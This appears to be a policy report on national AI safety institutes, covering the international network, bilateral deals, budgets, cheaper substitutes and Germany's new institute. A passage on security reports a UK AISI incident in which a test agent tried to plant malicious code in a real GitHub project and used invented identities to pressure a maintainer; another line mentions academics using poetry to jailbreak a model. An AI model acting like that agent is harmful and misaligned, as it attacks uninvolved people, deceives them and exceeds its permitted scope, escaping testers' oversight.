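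Another problem is that AI testing methods change quickly. A medicines authority that took six years to join would still be inspecting factories by broadly familiar methods, but an AI institute might have replaced most of its tests several times in that period. Members would need to check its skills more often, which would take up more of the time that CSIS worries about.

Passing such a test would not give a country access to the most sensitive work either. The Common Criteria arrangement mainly covers certificates that require relatively limited scrutiny, and a smaller group of European countries has long had a separate agreement for more demanding ones. AI institutes would probably divide their work in a similar way, with many countries comparing language tests and a few trusted allies discussing how to make a model carry out a cyberattack.

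### Agreements between two institutes

Two governments can cooperate without waiting for the whole Network. Britain and Australia agreed that their institutes would share what they learn about models' capabilities, do joint research and exchange staff (ITPro, *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*). The Canadian and South Korean institutes signed a memorandum in July 2026 agreeing to exchange information on risks and tests and to consult each other regularly (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding*, 2026).

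All four countries are Network members, so these cases do not show that an outsider could get the same terms. The announcements also do not mention access to unreleased models.

Germany is a more encouraging example for outside countries, because it got its joint statement with Britain in June 2026 without a seat of its own. In April, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall had already said that Britain would work with other "middle powers", including Germany, and that many countries wanted to learn from UK AISI's test of Mythos (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Germany's economic weight and close ties with Britain surely helped, and a smaller country may find it harder to get a meeting.

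A government without an institute can sign a bilateral agreement but will struggle to use it. If UK AISI offers to host two testers for six months, the partner needs two testers to send and a team for them to return to. If UK AISI shares a new method, the partner needs people to run it on other models and report the results. An institute can therefore make a bilateral agreement more useful even if the country never gets a seat in the Network.

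### Diplomacy without a seat

Leaders can also press for international rules without having anyone who tests models. The prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland did so on 21 September 2026, when they launched a call for control of frontier AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission. The count was 21 countries a day later, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

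Besides testing before release, the signatories want governments to coordinate standards and tell each other about serious incidents. They also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. A country could get this access through its own institute, a shared one or a partner's. The signatories also ask UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI systems reach certain capabilities.

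The table compares the signatories of the call, as Finland first listed them, with those of the Paris Declaration of 9 November.

| | Call for control, 21 September 2026 | Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network members | Australia, Canada, the EU (through the Commission), Kenya, Singapore | Canada, France, Japan, United Kingdom |
| EU countries without their own seat | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain | Finland, the Netherlands |
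| Countries with no representation in the Network | Bahrain, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Norway, South Africa, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | Bahrain, Norway, Sierra Leone |

Most of the countries that signed the call had no seat of their own in the Network, and eight had no representation in it at all. Canada was the only Network member to sign both documents. Neither document requires a signatory to have an institute.

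Signing the call commits a country to little. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it is not binding, creates no UN agency and does not say which capabilities should trigger a meeting. Guterres welcomed the initiative, but governments would still have to negotiate these matters. Britain, France, Japan, India, the United States and China did not sign.

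The Paris Declaration involves fewer governments but includes some of the companies. The Government of the Netherlands' text commits signatories to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and create a public repository, which could include benchmarks and instructions for attacking a model's safeguards. Developers also commit to being able to shut down models under their control, including during training.

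The repository could be more useful to Sierra Leone than a seat in the Network. The country's universities and officials could use the material without asking to join anything. But the declaration sets no deadlines or penalties, and Google, Meta and xAI did not sign it. The signatories still have to build the repository and decide what is too sensitive to include.

Norway and Finland had political standing and well-connected leaders, which mattered more at this stage than technical staff. An institute could become more useful if governments negotiate the details. For example, they might discuss whether states should meet when a model can complete UK AISI's 32-step attack on a company network. A tester who has run similar attacks could tell diplomats whether that threshold is too high or whether developers could easily stay just below it. The country could also borrow such a tester from a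 university or an ally.

### Do separate bodies divide the world or make it fairer?

Critics of separate national bodies fear that each will invent its own tests. CSIS describes a company that has to prove its product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions, which can make selling in all of them too expensive. Small companies would suffer most, because a large developer can pay for lawyers and engineers to handle each jurisdiction.

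This problem arises when regulators adopt incompatible tests. Most institutes cannot cause it on their own, because they have no power to keep a product off the market. A new institute may even prevent it if it uses Inspect, follows the Network's guidance and publishes its methods, because its regulator can then adopt an existing test. The risk is greater if a government founds an institute to support distinctive national rules, or requires its staff to use only domestic methods.

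Separate organisations also divide the attention of the few officials who understand the subject. A small country might have three people who can judge a safety test. If they attend meetings of the Shanghai organisation, the UN, SC 42 and the Network's partners, they will have little time left for testing.

Supporters of new bodies answer that the Network consists largely of rich states. Kenya is its only member from the developing world, and it has no members from South Asia, Latin America or the Middle East. Chaudhuri argues that tests designed in London or San Francisco poorly reflect the languages, markets and risks of developing countries. The joint language tests support part of his argument, because local reviewers found faults that a translator alone would have missed. Shrivastava argues more broadly that the United States and China should not settle safety rules without India and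 other countries.

More institutes would not automatically make the system fairer. Germany and the United Arab Emirates can afford skilled testers more easily than Sierra Leone or Moldova. If every country has to build its own institute to be heard, the Network may expand only to the next-richest states. Shared regional institutes and public test results would help poorer countries more, provided those countries have some say in what gets tested.

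If governments used common methods and let more countries add to them, they could get much of the fairness without splitting into rival camps. That would work for safety tests in Swahili or Telugu, but it would not settle how much risk is acceptable or who can stop a dangerous model, because governments disagree about those questions for political reasons.

The United States opposes binding rules. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected global governance of AI by international bodies. A year later, as leaders prepared to issue a call for control of AI, President Donald Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

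Yet the United States belongs to the Network and strongly influenced its first guidance. It accepts cooperation on how to measure AI systems but resists worldwide rules about what companies may do with them. As long as that continues, the Network is unlikely to agree on binding limits, and a seat will mostly give a country a say in test methods. Membership also does not protect a country from American restrictions, as the White House showed when it asked British testers to wait.

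A country that wants binding rules has to pursue them outside the Network. It could support the proposed UN institution, where it could take part without the Network's permission. The G20 is another possibility, since it includes both India and China, and Stanciuc reports that Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency. If the United States refused to join, the other countries could still make developers accept common tests before selling in their markets. They would have more leverage together than alone, but they could not force an American company to test a model it kept in the United States.

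## What a national body costs and what could replace it

None of this diplomacy requires an institute. The British institute spends tens of millions of dollars a year, while a few specialists who read other institutes' findings and advise ministers would cost less than one million.

### What the existing institutes spend

Governments' published spending figures are hard to compare. The UK's AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. In May 2026 The Indian Express put the government's total backing at £360 million, without saying how many years that covered. Part of it probably comes from the 2025 Spending Review, which gave the institute £240 million according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October the government announced another £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), again without giving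 a period. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) confirms that the Budget a few days later still included the money.

CAISI, the American body, has about $10 million for 2026. The British institute's yearly budget of £66 million (about $88 million) is eight or nine times that. The £360 million (about $480 million) is not a yearly figure, so comparing it with CAISI's budget would wrongly suggest a 48-fold difference.

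The US government wants to narrow that gap. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $16 million on top of CAISI's $11 million base, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the planned total as $28 million. Congress was still working on the request when the update was presented in June.

| Institute | Amount | Period covered | Staff |
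|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, yearly funding | £66 million | One financial year | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
| UK AISI, total backing | £360 million | Not stated | Roughly 100, as reported in May 2026 |
| UK AISI, addition of October 2026 | £120 million | Not stated | – |
| CAISI (United States) | About $10 million | 2026 | About a dozen in October 2024 |
| CAISI, as requested | $27 million | Fiscal year 2027 | 34 additional posts |
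| Canada | C$50 million | Five years | – |
| Singapore | $37 million | Set-up money from 2022 | – |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Set-up money | – |
| Japan and France | Unclear in 2024 | – | – |

The Canadian figure comes from HRD's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The Singapore and EU figures come from Araujo and colleagues (October 2024) and are for setting up the bodies, so they give little indication of what the bodies spend now.

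Some budgets also leave out help from a larger organisation. South Korea's institute belongs to a state research centre, India's relies on laboratories at universities and companies, and Australia first took part in the Network through its national science agency. These organisations probably pay for some of the buildings, computers or staff. A country without similar organisations would have to cover those costs itself.

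### Which costs grow with the number of models

Most of an institute's costs barely change with the number of models it tests. It needs a director whom developers and ministers take seriously, secure computers and premises, vetted staff, and lawyers who can negotiate access agreements. It also needs at least one specialist for each danger it covers. An expert on biological weapons can assess several models a year, but the institute must employ that expert even if it tests only one.

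Computing is partly a fixed cost. UK AISI has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and its budget of £66 million a year is very unlikely to cover building them. A country without a national supercomputer would have to buy or rent chips. Running 16 chips all year would take about 140,000 chip-hours, so each extra dollar in the hourly price per chip would add about $140,000 a year.

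Each additional model adds the cost of running the tests, paying people to check the answers, and repeating the work when the developer updates the model. The computation can be cheap. A run of UK AISI's most advanced cyber test cost about $50 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so a thousand runs would cost about $50,000. Testing a chatbot with ordinary questions costs far less per question than running a long cyberattack.

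Expert time is the larger expense. NIST expects CAISI to publish four reports on frontier models in 2027 with its existing budget, or eight with the increase, rising to 12 a year by 2029. If the budget stayed at $27 million, spending per report would fall from about $3.4 million to $2.3 million. CAISI also does other work, so these figures are not the cost of a test, but they suggest that a new team should expect to produce less in its first years.

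### A yearly budget for 25 people

NIST's request for an extra $16 million is a useful starting point for estimating the cost of a small national body because it would pay for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year. (NIST plans 34 posts but assumes they will be empty for a quarter of the time.) Salaries and benefits make up only $5.1 million of the request. NIST would spend about the same amount on research contracts and outside services, and much of the rest on equipment and utilities.

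The table applies these figures to two hypothetical bodies. The full version pays American salaries and buys as much equipment and outside help as NIST plans to. The lean version is in a country with lower salaries and mainly runs tests that other institutes have written.

| Item | Assumption | Full version, $ thousand | Lean version, $ thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | 5 senior specialists at $169,279, 17 other professionals at $143,913 and 3 support staff at $77,771; half these rates in the lean version | 3,526 | 1,763 |
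| Benefits | 37 per cent of salaries, as in NIST's request | 1,304 | 652 |
| Equipment, maintenance, communications and utilities | NIST's amounts; half in the lean version | 4,087 | 2,044 |
| Use of commercial models | 12 models a year, 1,000 test runs each, $50 a run | 600 | 600 |
| Research contracts and outside services | NIST's amounts; none in the lean version | 5,095 | 0 |
| Travel, supplies and other goods | NIST's amounts; half in the lean version | 959 | 480 |
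| **Total** | | **15,571** | **5,539** |

Only the salaries, the benefits ratio, NIST's spending plans and the $50 price come from published figures. The mix of staff, the number of models and runs, and all the reductions in the lean version are assumptions. NIST does not list computing separately, so the equipment line is a rough substitute for it. Some of NIST's other lines may already include the use of commercial models.

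Neither version includes rent or the cost of fitting out secure premises, because NIST already has a campus. A body that starts in an empty building would need a larger budget, especially in its first year.

Even so, the full version would cost less than a fifth of what UK AISI spends. The lean version would cost somewhat less than Canada's average of C$10 million a year, which is about $7 million at the exchange rate in OMFIF's 2024 comparison, *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*.

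If the full version tested four models instead of 12, it would save only $400,000 on test runs, and its spending per model would rise from $1.3 million to $3.8 million. A government that expects to test only a few models a year therefore has good reason to share an institute with other governments.

For the same reason, free credits from developers are a poor bargain. OpenAI and Anthropic are giving Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is investing in the lab. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, whereas a safety institute judges the companies' products and so has more reason to worry about depending on them. The institute would avoid most of this dependence by paying for commercial models itself, which takes up only 4 per cent of the full budget and 11 per cent of the lean one.

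Higher pay would matter more. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000). Paying all 22 specialists in the full version that much would add $1.4 million a year, including benefits. Even then, the body could not compete with AI companies on pay. Many of UK AISI's staff turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars, and one $2 million package would take more than half of the full version's salary budget.

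### The cost in scarce specialists

A rich small country may find $15 million more easily than 22 suitable specialists. The posts in NIST's request include five AI evaluation scientists, two senior experts in offensive cybersecurity and someone to work on AI standards. A cybersecurity agency, a regulator or a standards delegation would also want any of them.

Suppose only 40 people in a country can do this work, and half of them work for companies they do not want to leave. An institute with 22 specialists would have to hire the other 20 and two people from abroad. The regulator would then have nobody to judge a company's safety report, and the country's seat in SC 42, the international committee for AI standards, might go to a generalist.

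A country also needs an institute's security experts in emergencies. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In such an emergency, the institute's experts could help repair the country's servers, but only by abandoning their tests.

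Britain can afford both an AI safety institute and stronger cyber defences. Its October package includes £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and £60 million for a national cyber shield. Together these come to slightly more than the addition to UK AISI's budget. A poorer government that pays for an institute first may learn how dangerous a new model is before it can replace or fix the hospital software that the model can break into.

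An institute can also increase the supply of specialists. Xander Davies, the American who leads UK AISI's attacks on models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. People who would never apply to a standards office may want to work on frontier models, and some may later move to a regulator. But UK AISI could offer Davies access to unreleased models and well-known colleagues. A new institute in an outside country can promise neither, so at first it is likely to recruit mostly from the country's other public bodies.

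A government can pay specialists to stay in the country without employing them in an institute. Canada does this by supporting professors. The Logic (2026) reports that the research organisation CIFAR allocated C$24 million to 42 AI professors at nine universities, an average of about C$570,000 each. Professors have their own research and students, so they can't replace full-time testers, but a regulator or cybersecurity agency could ask them for advice.

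Before founding an institute, a government could list the people it hopes to hire and ask their current employers what work would stop if they left. If that work includes patching hospital systems or supervising AI in banks, the institute's budget understates what the country would give up.

### Five substitutes

A country can do some of an institute's work without building one. The table compares five alternatives with a 25-person national body on the three kinds of regulatory influence. The ratings are judgements, and a well-run alternative could do better than a weak institute.

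| Substitute | Domestic rules | Developers' conduct | International rules and standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in an existing agency | Keeps most | Keeps some | Keeps most, if staff have time for it |
| Universities under a small hub | Keeps some | Keeps some, by publishing faults | Keeps influence on test methods, gives up most in negotiations |
| Regional institute | Keeps some | Could gain, if members bargain together | Could gain as a group, but each country gives up its own voice |
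| Paid outside evaluators | Keeps most, if officials can judge the results | Keeps little | Gives up most |
| A partner's results | Keeps some | Gives up nearly all | Gives up most |

### A unit in an existing agency

Several institutes are units of larger organisations. UK AISI is a directorate of a government department, CAISI is part of NIST, and Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency. Singapore gave the work to an existing research centre. A unit can use its host's premises, lawyers and payroll from the first day, and can start with five people instead of 25.

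A small body can grow quickly if ministers want it to. UK AISI began as a taskforce in April 2023 and became an institute that November. An outside country could also start with a taskforce, then decide whether to build a larger body once it knows if anyone uses the results.

Many poorer countries have institutions that could house such a unit. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) counts 39 African countries with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime and 36 with data protection laws. The continent also has teams that respond to computer incidents, though none of these teams had an AI safety office at the time. Officials who already investigate breaches could learn to test the chatbots that public services use and report serious faults directly to a minister or regulator.

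The host's other work is the main threat to the unit. During an emergency like the one over PHP, the head of a cybersecurity agency would probably send everyone to repair websites. The unit also competes for money with the host's other programmes. NIST's 2027 budget request would more than double CAISI's funding but cut quantum research by 32 per cent and biotechnology research by 35 per cent. In another year, the AI unit's budget could be cut instead. A minister can reduce these risks by giving the unit its own budget line and a few staff whom the host cannot reassign.

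Developers may take a team of five less seriously than an institute with a well-known director. But few outside countries would get access to unreleased models in any case, and a small unit can test released ones.

### Universities under a small hub

Canada combines a government institute with university research. The government is contributing C$27 million to CIFAR for the institute's research stream. If that money comes out of the institute's C$50 million budget, more than half of the budget goes to outside researchers. The programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*).

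UK AISI also pays outside researchers up to £200,000 per project from a £5 million fund, as Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports. A government could pay for about 20 projects of that size with what the lean body costs in a year. Professors could study safeguards in local languages or help draft a standard while keeping their university jobs.

University researchers can also find faults that companies should fix. The Indian Express mentions academics in Italy who used poetry to trick an AI model into giving instructions for a bomb.

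Universities are a poor substitute for a national body when a government needs an answer quickly or in secret. A researcher with a two-year grant can't easily drop a project to test a new model within days. University researchers also usually want to publish their work, and many have no security clearance. The hub therefore needs at least a few permanent staff to handle urgent or confidential questions. It should start hiring them early, because recruitment can take a long time, as it did when India was looking for a director.

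### A regional institute

Segun and colleagues propose one institute for the whole of Africa. It would test models developed on the continent, study the risks there and advise governments on policy. It would partner with universities and civil society groups, and local teams would work on specific problems, such as AI-generated lies meant to sway public opinion. The institute would also help national regulators and present African priorities abroad.

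An African AI safety institute would need far more computing power to test frontier models than most African researchers have. Segun and colleagues report that Africa hosts less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers. They want the institute to secure access to advanced computing but do not give a budget for it.

The proposal is part of a larger plan that also calls for tests in more than 25 African languages, an early-warning system for deepfakes and organised disinformation, and an annual African Union forum on AI safety. The forum would have a mandate of at least ten years and would negotiate with technology companies on behalf of its members. In these negotiations, a regional approach could achieve more than separate institutes, because a company would find most of a continent harder to ignore than one small market.

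Sharing an institute also reduces each country's share of the fixed costs. If the 55 members of the African Union divided the full 25-person budget equally, each would pay about $283,000 a year. The institute would need more staff to cover so many languages, and richer members would probably pay more than poorer ones. But the members could share one expert on biological weapons instead of each having to find their own.

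Countries that shared an institute would have to agree on where to put it and which languages to test models in first. The host country would gain jobs and regular contact with the staff, while other members might lose specialists to it. Each government would still have to turn the findings into its own rules. A regulator in Malawi that urgently needed a model tested might have to wait while the institute handled requests from larger members. The founding agreement could set aside part of the institute's time for requests from small states.

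A smaller group could reach agreement more easily. If the five Nordic countries shared the full version, each would pay about $3.1 million a year. In Southeast Asia, Singapore's institute has already tested models in several of its neighbours' languages. The neighbours could pay it to do more, but Singapore would control the tests unless they also negotiated a say in the programme.

### Paying evaluators or relying on a partner

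A government can buy an evaluation, much as it buys an audit, without founding an institute. Before a health ministry gives nurses a chatbot, for instance, it could pay a company or university to check whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice in the local language. It could then refuse to sign the contract until the supplier fixed any faults.

Officials still need to know which tests to ask for and whether to trust the results. A contractor might use only easy questions, or an automated grader that works poorly in the country's language, and a ministry without specialists would not notice. Some evaluators may hope for work from the developers they judge. The government can ask them to disclose such ties and insist on owning the test questions and results, so that it can give the next contract to someone else.

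Contractors take much of what they learn with them when they leave, so the country may end up with a good report but nobody who can discuss it at a standards meeting.

Relying on a partner is the cheapest choice, since anyone can read what UK AISI publishes. To use these reports, a government needs perhaps three specialists to explain what the results mean for its own banks or power stations. At NIST's pay rates, they would cost about $0.6 million a year with benefits, roughly a tenth of the lean budget.

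However, the partner decides what to test and is unlikely to test in a language that few of its own citizens speak. It can also lose access to models, as UK AISI did in September. A country that only reads the results has no findings of its own to give a developer and little to offer other testers.

A country without its own institute can gain a small say in a partner's programme by helping to fund it. Canada, through CIFAR, committed C$1 million to the UK-led Alignment Project (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The money supports four Canadian projects, each with up to C$165,000 a year. Canada has its own institute, but a country without one might negotiate a similar arrangement that lets its researchers work on questions that matter at home.

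A government can also combine these substitutes. Three specialists in an existing agency could read the partners' results, and five university projects, each funded at up to £200,000 a year, could cover local languages and risks. Together these would cost about $2 million a year. They would give ministers and regulators much of the advice they need, and the researchers could contribute to international test methods. But the country could not carry out a confidential test of a new frontier model, even if a developer offered the chance.

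## What makes a national body credible

A developer will let only people it trusts test its model confidentially. A national body also needs the trust of other institutes, its own country's regulators and the public, and each looks for something different.

### Whom the body has to convince

Besides secrecy and skill, developers care about who else will see the results. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that a company deciding whether to share an unreleased model needs to know whether the body is a scientific partner or an office that may later move into regulation.

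Testers at other institutes want results they can repeat. If a new body reports that a model planned a cyberattack, they will ask for the questions, the settings and the number of attempts, and then run the test themselves. Regulators care more about timing. An official deciding whether a product may stay on the market has little use for a finding about a version the developer has already replaced.

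Most citizens can't judge a test method, but they can see whether a national body ever publishes something that embarrasses a company or a minister, and whether it admits its own mistakes.

A national body faces conflicting demands. A company wants to keep an unrepaired fault in its model confidential, while a hospital that uses the model wants to hear about it at once. If the body decides such cases one at a time, each group can suspect it of favouring the others. It can reduce that suspicion by stating in advance what it tests, who sees the results and when it publishes them.

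### The design of 2024 and what has changed

Araujo and colleagues thought in October 2024 that the British, American and Japanese institutes had benefited from handling only a narrow part of their governments' work on AI. They were small, and they took no part in decisions such as allocating budgets, which need slow procedures to be fair.

The technical focus also helped the institutes recruit. Paul Christiano, who pioneered a way of training models on human feedback, joined the American institute. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on having AI systems debate each other so that people can judge their answers, joined the British one. Critics already complained that the institutes neglected subjects such as bias, duplicated the work of standards organisations and might be too close to the companies to be impartial.

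Most institutes still follow this design, but their circumstances have changed. They now test agents that can act on the internet, so a careless test can do harm. The American institute has a new name and mission. In South Korea, a ministry with legal powers works alongside the institute, and Australia plans a regulator that would do the same, so an institute's findings may lead to an order or a fine even if the institute has no legal powers.

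### A mandate with limits

A mandate should make clear to outsiders which risks the body studies and which it leaves to others. Without limits, any ministry with an AI problem can send the body work, and experts hired to study biological weapons may spend their time reviewing school software. Developers would probably be the first to notice the lack of limits, because their lawyers will read each new task as a sign of what the body may do next.

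A mandate can also be too narrow. Pralle and colleagues give the example of a specialised model, trained on genomes, that might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. A body that could study only the general-purpose models covered by the EU's rules on systemic risk would have to ignore it. Pralle and colleagues recommend a definition that does not depend on today's model designs or on whether a company keeps its model closed, but warn that a very broad idea of "frontier AI" could leave the staff with too much to cover.

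### Specialists and their pay

Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, advises the government to start by hiring a technical head with an international reputation, who would then assemble the founding team. Bitkom bases this advice on the British taskforce that became UK AISI, which hired leading researchers and people from AI companies in its first eleven weeks. The prime minister personally helped recruit them.

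Bitkom also wants the government to release money only as suitable people are hired. Otherwise a new body may fill its posts with whoever is available, just to spend its budget by the end of the year. Good applicants quickly notice this and stay away, but ministers may not find out until much later, when a developer declines to cooperate.

Civil service pay makes recruitment harder. Pralle and colleagues cite the payroll company Rise, which reports that pay for specialists in AI safety and alignment has risen by 45 per cent since 2023. Rise is a commercial source and the figure is rough, but a body with a fixed public pay scale is unlikely to have kept up. Bitkom expects the work and the freedom to do it well to attract people more than money, but it still wants the institute to be able to pay above the public scale.

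### Security in both directions

A national body has to protect the models it tests from theft and, when it tests agents, keep them from reaching other people's computers.

*What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes a failure at UK AISI in July 2026. During cyber tests, AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It used several invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. The testers had deliberately given the agent internet access and were not actively monitoring it.

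UK AISI's own staff discovered the mistake, disclosed it and began changing their methods. Wählisch credits the institute for this. A new body might instead hear of such a mistake from the victim. It might also find it harder to recover, because it would have no record of good work to set against the mistake.

Wählisch recommends strict control of outside connections, continuous monitoring, clear limits on what agents may do, and an independent review of serious incidents. A small team could begin by testing agents without an internet connection, but it would miss some dangers, because testers often give a model tools and open access to find abilities that ordinary tests do not reveal.

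### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its revised mission gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness. Wählisch takes this as a sign that a new government can easily change an institute's direction, including its research priorities, relations with companies and choice of risks.

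The change reached the institute's partners about a year later. The news site MeriTalk reports that on 29 May 2026 NIST changed the name of the AI Safety Institute Consortium to the NIST AI Consortium. More than 280 organisations had joined to help develop guidelines for measuring AI. The consortium's new, wider scope includes promoting the use of American AI. Existing members did not have to reapply, but to stay they had to sign an amendment accepting the new scope, even if they had joined to work on safety.

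The new government changed the institute's purpose but did not destroy its competence, and much of the technical work continued. The consortium has task groups on evaluation methods, on chemical and biological security, and on bias and other limitations of generative AI. CAISI still evaluates frontier models, and American methods strongly influenced the Network's first guidance.

CAISI's new purpose affects whom it can convince. American developers may feel more comfortable with a tester that wants their industry to succeed, but a foreign government has reason to wonder whether it would publish a finding that hurt American sales. This is a reason for caution, though it doesn't show that CAISI has suppressed any findings.

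The American case also weakens the argument that an institute without regulatory powers stays out of political disputes. The American institute had no such powers, and a new administration redirected it anyway.

Wählisch suggests stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings as partial protection. A country could also write the mandate into law. A government with a majority could still change it, but would have to debate the change in parliament. Staff usually feel political pressure first and may not be free to talk about it. Outsiders can at least compare the body's published plans from year to year.

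### Independence from developers

A body that relies on companies for access to their models may hesitate to criticise those companies. Wählisch points out that companies can say in their reports that a government tested a model without disclosing what the testers found or whether the testers considered the fixes adequate. Readers may take this as government approval.

A body could ask each developer to let it publish its own short summary of any test the company mentions in public. A new institute with little to offer may not get that agreement, but it can still protect itself by spending part of its time testing open-weight models and commercial products it has paid for.

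Outsiders cannot easily detect this kind of dependence, because they never see the criticisms that testers decide not to make. A public list of every completed test would help. For confidential tests, the body could withhold the results but list the date and the reason for secrecy, so that journalists and members of parliament would know what to ask about.

### Methods that others can repeat

When an institute publishes a score without its questions or settings, other testers cannot reproduce it and stop relying on it. But an institute cannot always publish everything, because instructions for breaking a model's safeguards would help criminals. A national body could publish its software, scoring rules and harmless sample questions, and show the dangerous questions only to institutes with secure premises.

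UK AISI also presents research at leading AI conferences and has published a study in *Science*, according to Bitkom. Reviewers examine such work before it appears. Review takes too long for a warning about a new model, but it suits methods that testers will reuse.

### A rule for serious findings

Someone has to decide what happens when the testers find a serious danger. Wählisch asks which authority can then demand a correction, when other agencies must get involved, and when the public should hear about it. He warns that without answers, an institute could produce "technically impressive research that leads to zero changes".

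Pralle and colleagues are more worried about telling regulators too much. They suggest that a German institute might share only general findings about frontier AI, and withhold confidential information about a particular developer that an authority could use against that developer. But if one company's model reliably helped users design a pathogen and the company refused to fix it, a regulator given only a general warning would know what kind of danger exists but not which product to investigate.

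An exception for severe faults that the developer has not fixed by a deadline would cover such a case, if the rule defines "severe" and names the official who decides. Developers could read the rule before sharing a model. A national body may be tempted to put off writing it because it won't be needed until the first emergency.

### Germany starts inside two existing agencies

Germany endorsed the Seoul statement on AI safety institutes in May 2024 but took more than two years to decide to set up its own. Anthropic's Mythos model made the matter more urgent. Germans worried publicly that attackers could use the model against the financial system, and the government initially had no access to it, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*.

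On 8 June 2026 Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided to create the institute (DE-AISI). The decision seems to have dealt mainly with how advanced models affect German cybersecurity.

The government began with what it called a "nucleus", a virtual institution that uses existing staff and skills at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which handles cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur). In early August, a ministry spokesperson said the nucleus was working and already in contact with the French and British institutes and the EU's AI Office. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* reports that the institute formally opened at the end of August, without a ceremony, under the name AISI Deutschland.

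Germany saved time by using existing agencies. It had a working unit about two months after its decision, whereas India took more than a year just to advertise for a director. But this approach also put the testers inside two authorities that enforce rules. On 29 July, a new law made the network agency Germany's market surveillance authority for the AI Act (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026), and the BSI has its own enforcement powers in information security.

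DE-AISI itself has a non-regulatory mandate, and the BSI has confirmed that the institute will not supervise the market. Pralle and colleagues doubt that this will be enough to reassure developers. The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, but the Bundesnetzagentur can ask it to act when the agency needs help with its own supervision. A company might therefore fear that a weakness it had revealed to the institute would end up in a request to the Commission. It would have no easy way to check that the agency's testers were not sharing files with its supervisors.

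### The dispute over scope

In the first phase, the BSI is responsible for "security" and the Bundesnetzagentur for "safety". News agencies have explained "safety" in very different ways. The dpa-AFX report mentions a self-driving car that detects an obstacle too late and a medical AI that misses a tumour. dpa's *Mehring fordert* describes a system that suggests a horror film to someone who asked for a children's film. Newswav's report describes models becoming dangerous for humanity. These are journalists' illustrations, but a developer would learn little from them about what the institute will test.

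Bitkom wants DE-AISI to study only large threats to national security and sovereignty. It lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI and mass manipulation. It would leave labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to the authorities that already deal with them. According to Wählisch, researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) favour a much wider remit that would include privacy, human oversight and the use of AI in employment, health care, public services and law enforcement.

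Bitkom's case for a narrow start is the stronger one, even though its members include nearly all the large global technology companies, which have an interest in a tester that stays away from regulation. Germany already has authorities for data protection and consumer protection, but it had no body for testing frontier models before DE-AISI. The DFKI researchers have a point about the longer term, since most Germans are more likely to encounter AI in a hospital or at work than in an attack with biological weapons.

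The government seems to be moving towards the wider version. It wants the institute to assess the opportunities of AI as well as the risks, and to pass security findings to businesses and civil society. The digital ministry has announced that a second phase will cover more subjects. Its state secretary, Thomas Jarzombek, said in a parliamentary debate that he wanted a team that could also help and defend, not a traditional authority (dpa-AFX, *KI-Debatte im Bundestag*). Bitkom had explicitly left operational defence out of its proposal. If the institute's few experts have to fight off attacks, they will have less time to test models.

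### The proposal for a state-owned company

Bitkom proposes turning DE-AISI into a GmbH, a limited liability company, owned by the federal government. Pralle and colleagues also consider this a promising option. The work would remain a state task, but the organisation doing it would have a private legal form. Their model is SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk innovation, which is also a federally owned GmbH and has its own statute.

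The main attraction of founding DE-AISI as a company is pay because, unlike a federal authority, a company does not have to follow public-sector wage agreements. But German law forbids organisations that depend on federal money from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. The SPRIND statute lets SPRIND make its own exceptions for compelling reasons. DE-AISI would need a similar provision, because the ban would still apply to it as a company.

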